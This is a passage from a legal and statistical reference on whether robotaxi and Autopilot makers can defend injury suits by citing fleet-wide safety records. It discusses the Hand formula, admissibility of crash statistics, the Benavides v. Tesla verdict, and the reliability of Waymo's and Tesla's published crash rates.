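Suppose the taxi company knows that one software fault causes four of its 40 injuries each year. Each injury causes $500,000 in losses, and removing the fault would cost $1 million a year. If those four victims can recover their losses, the company will remove the fault, because spending $1 million avoids $2 million in damages. If its average is a complete defense, it pays the victims nothing whether or not it removes the fault. Removing it would cut injuries from 40 to 36, but both figures are well below the 100 that human drivers caused, so the company would spend $1 million without reducing the damages it owes.

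The average can have this effect even if it is only a partial excuse. Suppose each victim would normally have an 80 percent chance of winning, but only a 40 percent chance once jurors hear about the company's record. The expected saving from removing the fault drops from $1.6 million to $800,000, which is less than the cost of removing it.

Unlike John, who has almost no influence on how many other people sneak in, the company is responsible for its whole record. If courts accept the average, the company has a strong reason to build a good one. Enoch and colleagues similarly note that people have more reason to avoid a first offense if courts will hold it against them later. They say it is an open question how these effects combine when an organization decides what precautions to take.

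In the toy city, a company's incentive to fix a fault depends on how close it is to the benchmark. A company with 102 injuries would pay a great deal to remove a fault that causes four, because getting down to 98 would excuse all the remaining injuries. A company with 40 is already below the benchmark and, as with Geistfeld's threshold, gains no further protection by improving.

### Which rate?

A court that is willing to use a rate still has to decide which one. Every rate is calculated from a group of cases, called a reference class, and every event belongs to many such groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who smokes and exercises regularly. If 3 percent of smokers and 0.1 percent of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, neither figure gives this person's risk.

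The problem came up in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, who was arrested at Kennedy Airport in New York in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin inside him. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. Prosecutors used figures for 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport to calculate a 99 percent chance that he had carried at least 2,090 grams on the earlier trips. An appeals court rejected this because it was not "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had carried, and he was eventually sentenced for the 427.4 grams alone. It is also difficult to state a general rule for choosing the right comparison group. Shonubi was a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge as well as a smuggler, though toll collectors are obviously the wrong group for estimating how much heroin he carried.

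With a taxi fleet, the choice can reverse the result. The table uses the passenger and pedestrian figures from the earlier risk-transfer example and adds invented ones for crosswalks. Both fleets have the same mileage.

| Reference class | Injuries, old taxis | Injuries, new fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 percent fewer |
| Passengers | 70 | 5 | 93 percent fewer |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 35 | 17 percent more |
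| Pedestrians in crosswalks | 10 | 14 | 40 percent more |
| Pedestrians in crosswalks, visible for at least three seconds | 4 | 3 | 25 percent fewer |

The company would quote the first row and the pedestrian the fourth. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The last row fits her accident best, but one more injury would have eliminated the difference between the fleets. If a company updates its software every few weeks, its annual figures also mix several versions and may include few miles driven by the version involved in her accident.

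*Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (Steele and Colyvan, 2023) describes naked statistical evidence as a probability from a single statistical model. Each row of the table is in effect a different model, and a company that presents only one leaves out the uncertainty about which to use. As defenders of statistics can point out, every kind of evidence has this problem. A witness who is right 70 percent of the time overall may be much worse at night or when she is nervous. But lawyers can question her about the light and her nerves, and they can test a fleet average in the same way by asking for the figures behind it.

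Software also allows a narrower reference class than anyone could construct for a human driver. Engineers could use the taxi's recorded sensor data to replay the scene 1,000 times on the software version it was running, with small changes in the light and the pedestrian's speed. Suppose the taxi fails to brake in 950 of the replays, but in only 10 after the engineers install the fix. These results are still frequencies, but they are sensitive to the fact in dispute, because software that could handle the scene would have produced different ones. That makes them more like a DNA match than a bus company's market share. The results would depend on how realistic the simulation was. The company also controls the sensor data and the software, so the pedestrian would probably need a court order to get the test done.

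## What courts compare a product with, and which statistics they admit

In most design cases, courts compare the product that hurt the plaintiff with a safer design of the same product. Replaying the taxi's crash with and without the braking fix would give a court roughly that comparison. A manufacturer who relies on the human benchmark instead may be rebutting a claim the plaintiff never made, and the judge may not let the jury hear the figures.

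### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

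B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Judges seldom give jurors the formula and usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. Lawyers and economists still use the formula as the standard way to analyze an untaken precaution.

Suppose an automated fleet kills eight people a year, where human drivers would have killed 20 over the same miles. For $1 million a year, the company could install a fix that would prevent two of the eight deaths and have no side effects. Each death counts here as a loss of $10 million, less than the US Department of Transportation assumes when it assesses new safety rules. The burden is $1 million and the expected loss is $20 million, so leaving out the fix is negligent, as it would be at any value of a life above $500,000.

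This calculation doesn't use the 20 deaths that human drivers would have caused, so the result would be the same if that number were 200 or nine. The company can truthfully say that its fleet saves 12 lives a year, but the fleet would save 14 with the fix.

Fleet-wide statistics do matter to the calculation if they measure the effects of the fix. The table changes its cost and side effects.

| The fix | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net benefit | Negligent to leave it out? |
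|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $1 million, no side effects | 2 | 0 | $20 million | Yes |
| Costs $1 million, some needless braking | 2 | 1 | $10 million | Yes |
| Costs $1 million, more needless braking | 2 | 2 | None | No |
| Costs $25 million, no side effects | 2 | 0 | $20 million | No |

A company would have an excellent statistical defense if it tested a proposed safety fix and found that the fix killed as many people as it saved.

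### A reasonable alternative design

Under the risk-utility test for design defects, the plaintiff makes much the same comparison by proposing a reasonable alternative design. Under the Restatement's commentary, the alternative must make the product safer overall. A change that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury is not enough if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Courts therefore compare the total harm from two versions of the same product.

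The test also counts a design's benefits, but they weigh against the alternative design only if adopting it would sacrifice them. The taxi company could argue that sparing 60 people a year is a very large benefit, but installing the braking fix would not bring back the human drivers. The company's record would be much more relevant if the pedestrian claimed that the fleet should not have been on the road at all, because the alternative would then be human driving. A plaintiff who faces a good record has little reason to make that claim.

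Marchant and Lindor expected this in 2012. They thought manufacturers would want to compare an automated vehicle with a conventional one, while plaintiffs would compare it with a slightly better automated vehicle. Manufacturers would usually lose the second comparison, because the cost of correcting one flaw looks small beside a serious injury. Marchant and Lindor saw this as a threat to a technology that could make the roads safer, and that concern is still the best argument for changing the law as Utah has. Their analysis also implies that, under ordinary law, the aggregate defense mostly relies on the wrong comparison.

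Hindsight makes their worry more serious. Suppose the company's engineers suspect 1,000 possible faults, each of which would cost $1 million to remove, and don't know which will hurt anyone. Removing them all would cost $1 billion and prevent at most eight deaths, worth $80 million at $10 million each. Removing a fault is therefore worth at most $80,000 on average, so it is reasonable not to spend $1 million on it. After a crash, however, the plaintiff's expert knows which fault caused it and can tell the jury that $1 million would have prevented a $10 million loss.

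A court that applies the Hand formula correctly uses the probability of harm as it appeared before the crash, but jurors may struggle to ignore what they now know. This is a good reason to ask what the company knew and when. The answer doesn't help the taxi company in the toy case, because its engineers had already identified the fault and written the fix.

### Which figures may the jury hear?

Evidence must first be relevant. In federal court, it need only have some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A fleet's record would probably pass this test for some purpose, such as showing that the company had reason to think its system was safe. But the judge can still exclude it if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors who hear that a fleet spares 60 people a year may feel that a verdict for the pedestrian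 would endanger those people, which has nothing to do with whether the taxi should have braked for her.

The federal rules also generally bar a party from using a person's character to prove what that person did on a particular occasion. A motorist accused of running a red light can't defend himself by proving that he is a careful driver. A robotaxi company makes a similar inference if it argues that one of its taxis drove carefully because its fleet generally does. The rule was written for people, though, and one reason for it is that people often act out of character, which is less true of software.

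A separate rule allows evidence of a person's habit or an organization's routine practice. If a taxi braked for a pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 replays of the same scene, that would look a lot like a habit. An injury rate over 20 million miles of varied driving is probably too general to count as one.

Manufacturers have long tried to show juries that their products rarely hurt anyone. In *Forrest v. Beloit Corp.* (2005), a case about a paper-making machine, the company presented testimony that it knew of no earlier accidents. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the company had not laid a proper foundation for that testimony. The court considered whether the history concerned substantially identical products used in similar circumstances, how many units were in use and for how long, and whether the company would have known about any accidents. A robotaxi company could have good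 evidence on the last two points, since its vehicles record their own miles and collisions. It would have more trouble showing similarity if it pooled data from several software versions and every kind of road.

In the all-terrain vehicle suits that Marchant and Lindor describe, courts generally excluded comparisons between vehicles, except on punitive damages. In *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Co.* (2006), brought by a woman paralyzed when her Ford Explorer rolled over, a California appeals court upheld the exclusion of Ford's evidence comparing the Explorer with other SUVs. It reasoned that a manufacturer can't defend a design by showing that its competitors' designs are no better.

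California's highest court softened that rule in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), a case about a pickup truck sold without electronic stability control as standard equipment. Evidence of what other manufacturers do may be admissible if it helps the jury judge the costs and trade-offs of a safer design, but a company still can't use it simply to argue that everybody else did the same.

### Complication rates in surgery

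*Mitchell v. Shikora* (2019), from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, is the closest medical parallel to the aggregate defense. Lanette Mitchell's surgeon cut into her bowel while opening her abdomen for a hysterectomy. She sued for negligence and asked the trial judge to exclude evidence that bowel injury is a known complication of the operation. The judge allowed the evidence, and the jury found for the defendants. An intermediate appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

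The Supreme Court thought that evidence of risks and complications could help jurors understand what the standard of care required. Without it, they might assume that a surgeon who cuts a patient's bowel must have been careless. The court recognized that the evidence might also lead jurors to excuse a careless injury as just one of the risks of surgery. It left in place an earlier rule that a patient's consent to those risks is generally irrelevant to whether the surgeon was careful.

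*Mitchell* is of limited help to a taxi company. The defendants used the evidence to show that this kind of injury can happen even when a surgeon is careful. They did not argue that the surgeon should be excused because his patients did better than average. The equivalent for a taxi company would be evidence that careful drivers also hit pedestrians who step out at the same distance. That would help Waymo in the Santa Monica case, but not a company whose taxi had three seconds to brake.

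A complication rate, like a crash rate, doesn't show how many of the injuries resulted from carelessness. A surgeon who injures the bowel in only one of every 1,000 operations could have caused each of those injuries by being careless.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit mentioned at the start of this reference, shows how these rules work when a company that has heavily advertised its safety record goes to trial. The undisputed facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

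On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, an undivided two-lane rural road that is mostly unlit. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it there. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's limit of 45 miles per hour and took it to 62.

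McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it as he approached a T-intersection. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes. The Tesla hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In the roughly three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He had often regained access by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the system. But the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

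Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee separately. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their claims against Tesla, and their claims for defective design and failure to warn went to trial in July 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design lacked three precautions. The table gives Tesla's answers from its post-trial motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025).

| Precaution the plaintiffs wanted | Tesla's answer |
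|---|---|
| Software that limits Autopilot to suitable roads | Over 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac, had such limits |
| A camera to check that the driver is paying attention | Only four cars had one, and sensing hands on the wheel was the usual method |
| Warnings and emergency braking for obstacles outside the lane | No car sold in 2019 could do this, and it would have made cars brake for things that weren't there |

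The plaintiffs compared Tesla's car with the same car plus a precaution, and Tesla compared it with other manufacturers' cars from the same year. Neither column includes a comparison between Autopilot and the average American driver. Florida law gives Tesla a reason for its comparison, because jurors in design cases must consider the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla's point about needless braking is also relevant under the Hand formula, because it concerns a side effect of the proposed fix.

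In the motion, Tesla used the idea behind the aggregate defense but not the mileage figures. It argued that features like Autopilot make most people's driving safer, even if a few reckless drivers take more risks because of them, and that liability would lead to more deaths by discouraging companies from developing them. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks Autopilot should not exist, but a weaker one to someone who wants it to have a better check on the driver, because the people it makes safer could still have used Autopilot with that check.

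Tesla did not dispute that it could have made one later improvement, a software update that alerted drivers more often. It had sent out the update in a December 2023 recall. Courts ordinarily don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because they don't want to discourage repairs. Judge Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, which settled what each side could tell the jury, allowed evidence of the recall only to show that the precaution was feasible. The rule on later repairs would not protect the toy taxi company, because its engineers wrote the braking fix before the crash.

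### Other Autopilot crashes

The plaintiffs wanted the jury to hear about many other Autopilot crashes, and Tesla wanted to exclude them all. Federal appellate precedent in Florida requires earlier accidents to be substantially similar to the one in dispute and not too remote in time. Their value as evidence must also outweigh any prejudice or confusion. Judge Bloom said she could not apply this test without more facts, so she ordered the plaintiffs to provide the following for each crash:

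- the year and model of the vehicle;
- the date;
- any differences between its version of Autopilot and McGee's;
- whether Autopilot was on;
- the type of collision;
- the alleged defect;
- a source for the facts that the rules against hearsay would allow;
- anything else that would help her judge the similarity.

The plaintiffs gave details of three crashes. One driver had been watching a movie, another was asleep, and the third was distracted for an unknown reason. Tesla replied that none of them had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object. In the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Judge Bloom admitted all three because the crashes did not have to be identical and every driver had been inattentive despite Tesla's monitoring. But she excluded 229 others, 211 of them from a federal report, because the plaintiffs had not supplied basic facts such as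 the vehicles' models and whether the crashes happened before or after McGee's.

A week later, she partly changed her mind. In the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), she accepted that the similarity test is looser when a plaintiff uses other accidents only to show that a company knew about a danger. The jury could therefore hear about whichever of the 211 crashes happened before McGee's. It could also hear Tesla's admissions about the other 18, but without further details. Tesla objected in its post-trial motion that the federal appeals court for Florida has never accepted the looser test.

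The plaintiffs in effect offered the 229 crashes as a statistic, and the first ruling shows that a count proves little about a defect when nobody knows which crashes it includes. A company that offers its average to show that a design is safe should face the same objection. "One crash per 4.85 million miles" doesn't identify the vehicle models, the software versions or the roads, so it would fail on most of the points in Judge Bloom's list. Tesla would struggle to object, because it had argued that different models, software and traffic conditions made other crashes too dissimilar to mention.

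The second ruling poses a different difficulty for the aggregate defense. A company that collects data on billions of miles has a good chance of noticing a recurring type of crash, so the data behind a favorable average can also be evidence that the company knew about a problem.

### What happened to Tesla's safety figures?

A witness for the plaintiffs attacked Tesla's published crash rates at the trial. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) quotes the testimony from notes sent to the site, with page references to the transcript. The witness, Mendel Singer, a statistician at Case Western Reserve University's medical school, assessed Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report, a series that compares crashes per mile with and without Autopilot. He said he knew of no independent study that had checked it against the raw data. He also said Tesla counted crashes differently for its own cars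 than for other cars, so a Tesla could hit a toddler without the crash counting if no airbag or seat-belt tensioner fired. He said he would have rejected the report at once if Tesla had submitted it to a journal he edited.

The jury also heard a recorded deposition in which Akshay Phatak, a Tesla engineer, said that before March 2018 Tesla kept no records of crashes per mile with Autopilot engaged. Tesla had been selling Autopilot since 2015, so it could not have relied on a measured crash rate when it decided to release the system, and figures collected later would have come too late for Geistfeld's test.

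It is unclear whether Tesla's own lawyers presented the fleet figures to the *Benavides* jury. The Daily Journal's *Plaintiffs' attorney grills Tesla expert over research methods* reports that they had called a statistician to testify at an earlier Autopilot trial in Riverside, California. The jury in that trial found for Tesla. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom's pretrial evidence orders did not decide whether Tesla could present its own safety statistics. The *Benavides* verdict therefore doesn't show that a court considered the aggregate defense and rejected it.

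The plaintiffs used Tesla's safety claims as evidence against it. The trial was among the first to test Elon Musk's claims that Teslas are the safest cars ever made, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Judge Bloom admitted some of Musk's public statements because Florida also uses the consumer expectations test, and the statements could help jurors decide what an ordinary buyer would expect Autopilot to do. By Tesla's account, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Musk had promoted Autopilot as the safest system on earth while knowing that drivers misused it. A company that advertises a superb safety record may therefore raise the standard a jury applies to its product.

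Much of the trial concerned evidence from McGee's own car. The police investigator testified that a Tesla technician had told him the car's data file was corrupted. Tesla complained afterwards that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data, even though the judge had found no bad faith and the plaintiffs' experts had eventually received the relevant data. Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up. Nobody can know whether the jurors agreed, but the dispute shows that a company can look suspicious when it publishes figures for its whole fleet and the data from one crash are hard to get.

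### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of the $129 million was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek (2026) called the verdict the first major victory for plaintiffs against Tesla in an Autopilot wrongful-death case, and reported that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

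Tesla's argument about the driver's conduct reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. The company remained liable for the rest because the jury could find both that McGee was reckless and that Tesla had made it too easy for him to be reckless.

The punitive damages are more open to challenge. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner* that the family of another driver killed while using Autopilot could not seek punitive damages because, in its view, Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards. (Judge Bloom had admitted the *Banner* crash as one of the three similar accidents.) So a company's general conduct may protect it from punitive damages even when it must still pay compensation, much as in the all-terrain vehicle cases. But the *Banner* court relied on industry practice rather than on a comparison with human drivers.

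Judge Bloom refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026. She said that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back innovations that benefit society, and that Florida caps such damages at three times the compensation. If the cap applies to Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla contends, punitive damages could be at most about $128 million. If it applies to the full $129 million, the limit would be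 $387 million, and the punitive award would fit under it.

Settlements compensate families sooner, but they have left courts few chances to rule on whether a fleet's safety record is admissible in Autopilot cases, or what it would excuse. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla settled on the eve of trial with the family of a driver named Huang, who hit a highway barrier while playing a game on his phone. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported a further settlement in September 2026.

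## How far the published safety figures can be trusted

If a judge lets a jury hear a company's crash rate, the jurors need to know who counted the crashes and what counted as a crash. Waymo's figures are fairly reliable by these standards, at least for injuries, but Tesla's are much harder to interpret.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, and people drove about 222 billion. Per mile, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the overall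 rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

### From 736 crashes to 64

The hardest part of the study was deciding which crashes to count. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. Until the agency amended the rule in 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those.

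Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, first removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there was no actual crash. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 percent qualified. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, and the cars were driverless in 64 of those. Dividing 64 by 50 million miles gives the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles.

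Other researchers might have classified some crashes differently, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of its driverless crashes, more than twice the 64 they counted. Chance also matters with a count this small. A standard 95 percent interval around 64 runs from about 49 to 82, which would put the reduction between about 60 and 76 percent.

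The study gives no rate for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 qualifying crashes, but nobody can calculate a rate without its mileage. Since publication is voluntary, a company could also stop publishing if its record got worse. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

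### Building a human benchmark

Waymo's own comparison is larger, covering the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five areas by June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. That works out to about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

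Waymo's employees produced these figures, but they took the crash records from the federal reports and published the data so others could check the results. The benchmark needs more scrutiny because it depends on several choices.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with a benchmark based on police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The result also applies only to the kind of driving Waymo does, which Quartz (2026) describes as confined to pre-mapped urban roads.

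NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower. The estimate is national and may not fit every city, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its rate for those is also 82 percent lower.

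Safety comparisons depend on which crashes are counted. The human benchmark per million miles is 3.77 injury crashes, 1.61 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 0.21 serious crashes. A company that counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but all injury crashes for human drivers would appear to cut crashes by more than half, even if its cars drove exactly like people. Injury labels can also differ. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, said in comments to NHTSA that it was unclear whether the severity levels in the federal reports follow the scale that police use.

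Some mistakes make a company look worse than it is. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so a critic who compared it with the national crash rate instead of the crashed-vehicle rate would overstate Waymo's relative danger by about three-quarters.

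A robotaxi on its way to pick somebody up has no one inside who could be injured. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but not the similar reduction in airbag crashes, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo includes drunk and distracted drivers in the average human crash rate because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also says it can't easily calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The average driver is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to deploy the cars, since those are the drivers they replace. But it is too lenient for judging whether a car meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Streetsblog (2026) likewise called the human bar "way too low".

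Waymo would probably pass a stricter test anyway. Suppose drunk and careless drivers account for half of the injury crashes in the benchmark but none of the miles, an assumption that favors the remaining drivers. Those drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 64 percent lower. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average, which is hard to believe because other people can still hit them.

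A study of insurance claims found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims across 25 million miles than the overall population of human-driven cars. Compared with only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features, Waymo had 90 percent fewer.

### What the average hides

The results vary a good deal between cities, and the two sources differ sharply on San Francisco. The last two columns give Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles.

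| Area | All police-reportable crashes (IIHS, to 2024) | Injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | Waymo's injury rate | Human injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76 percent fewer | 71 percent fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 35 percent fewer | 90 percent fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 71 percent fewer | 65 percent fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 4 percent more | 84 percent fewer | 0.52 | 3.25 |
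| Atlanta | Not covered | 87 percent fewer | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The Austin result in the IIHS study means little, because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The two sources cover different years, and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. Streetsblog suggests that the smaller reduction may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If people in San Francisco seldom report minor collisions, the human crash rate there will look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. Whatever the reason, a lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that Waymo crashes either 35 or 90 percent less than human drivers in the same city.

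The table also shows that Waymo's injury rate doesn't change much from place to place, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Most of the difference between a 71 percent reduction and a 90 percent reduction therefore comes from the human rate. If Waymo moved some of its miles from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall percentage reduction would increase even if its cars drove no better.

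The breakdown by type of crash favors the company more. Its cars were in about seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have been in 93. They were in nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have been in 65, and 15 between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have been in 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In the toy city, the new fleet injured more pedestrians than the old taxis did, but Waymo's figures show no sign of that kind of risk transfer. Seven crashes are too few to tell whether some pedestrians, such as children near schools, are doing worse than others.

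Waymo also pools data from all its software versions. The total is weighted toward recent versions, since the company had driven only 170 million miles by December 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo correctly says that splitting the data by version would make each result less certain. Any company whose product changes faster than its crashes accumulate has the same problem.

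### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Some arithmetic shows why. If a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of having none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

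*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

For 271.3 million miles, this 95 percent upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Koopman and Widen's figure of one American road death every 74 million miles equals about 1.35 per 100 million, and NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was lower, at about 1.2. Even with no deaths, Waymo could only just have shown a rate below the national average.

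Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in one of the other cars. The reporter Bigad Shaban described it as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo as it pulled into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died.

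That makes at least two fatal crashes, and probably no more than three, because Waymo's count of about three serious crashes includes fatal ones. The number could be higher if the company is still waiting for a police report on another crash.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

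A fleet with the national rate of 1.2 would average about 3.3 fatal crashes over this distance, and would have two or fewer about 37 percent of the time. Two deaths are therefore compatible with a fleet much less deadly than average and with one somewhat more deadly. If Waymo's rate stayed at two per 271 million miles, the upper bound would drop below 1.2 only after about 1.6 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, that would take over six more years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

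The national rate is only a rough comparison, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes rural roads and freeways. The drop in serious crashes from 58 to three is much firmer evidence, and a fleet with so few serious crashes is unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do. Still, a company that tells a court its cars have already saved lives is inferring this from serious crashes rather than from a count of deaths.

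A fatality count also includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, and in both of these crashes another road user ran into the Waymo or the queue it was in. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. With numbers this small, a few crashes like these can account for most of the rate.

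### Reading the crashes one by one

Finding out how often Waymo's cars were to blame requires reading the crash reports. A reporter for Understanding AI read the reports for 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or an airbag deployment.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction | 12 |
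| Somebody else ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| The Waymo was not hit at all | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The four unclear cases include the girl in Santa Monica. The article also mentions possible mistakes by Waymo in a few other crashes, such as stopping in a no-stopping zone or braking for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. With these added, Waymo may have shared the blame in about eight of the 78 crashes, or roughly 10 percent. If that is right, its record resembles the top row of the earlier table of fault crashes, where the chance of fault given an uncertain witness is only 21 percent.

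There are two problems with using the 10 percent figure that way. First, Waymo wrote the crash reports. Second, most of the 78 crashes were rear-end collisions or other crashes in which somebody hit a Waymo. The Santa Monica crash was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and could plausibly bear some responsibility, so the figure provides almost no evidence about cases in which a taxi hits a pedestrian.

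The reports also include a kind of harm that Waymo's comparison leaves out, because Waymo counts only crashes in which its vehicle makes contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV pulling around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nobody hit the Waymo, so the comparison doesn't count the crash. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, since police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. But excessive caution seems to be the most common mistake Waymo's cars make, and a car that stops in a bad place can easily cause a crash without being hit.

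### Tesla's mileage figures

Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report compares miles per crash with Autopilot on to an average for all American driving. In 2023, Tesla quoted one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and an average of one per 652,000 miles, which implies 87 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot. That reduction is larger than the one IIHS found for Waymo, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

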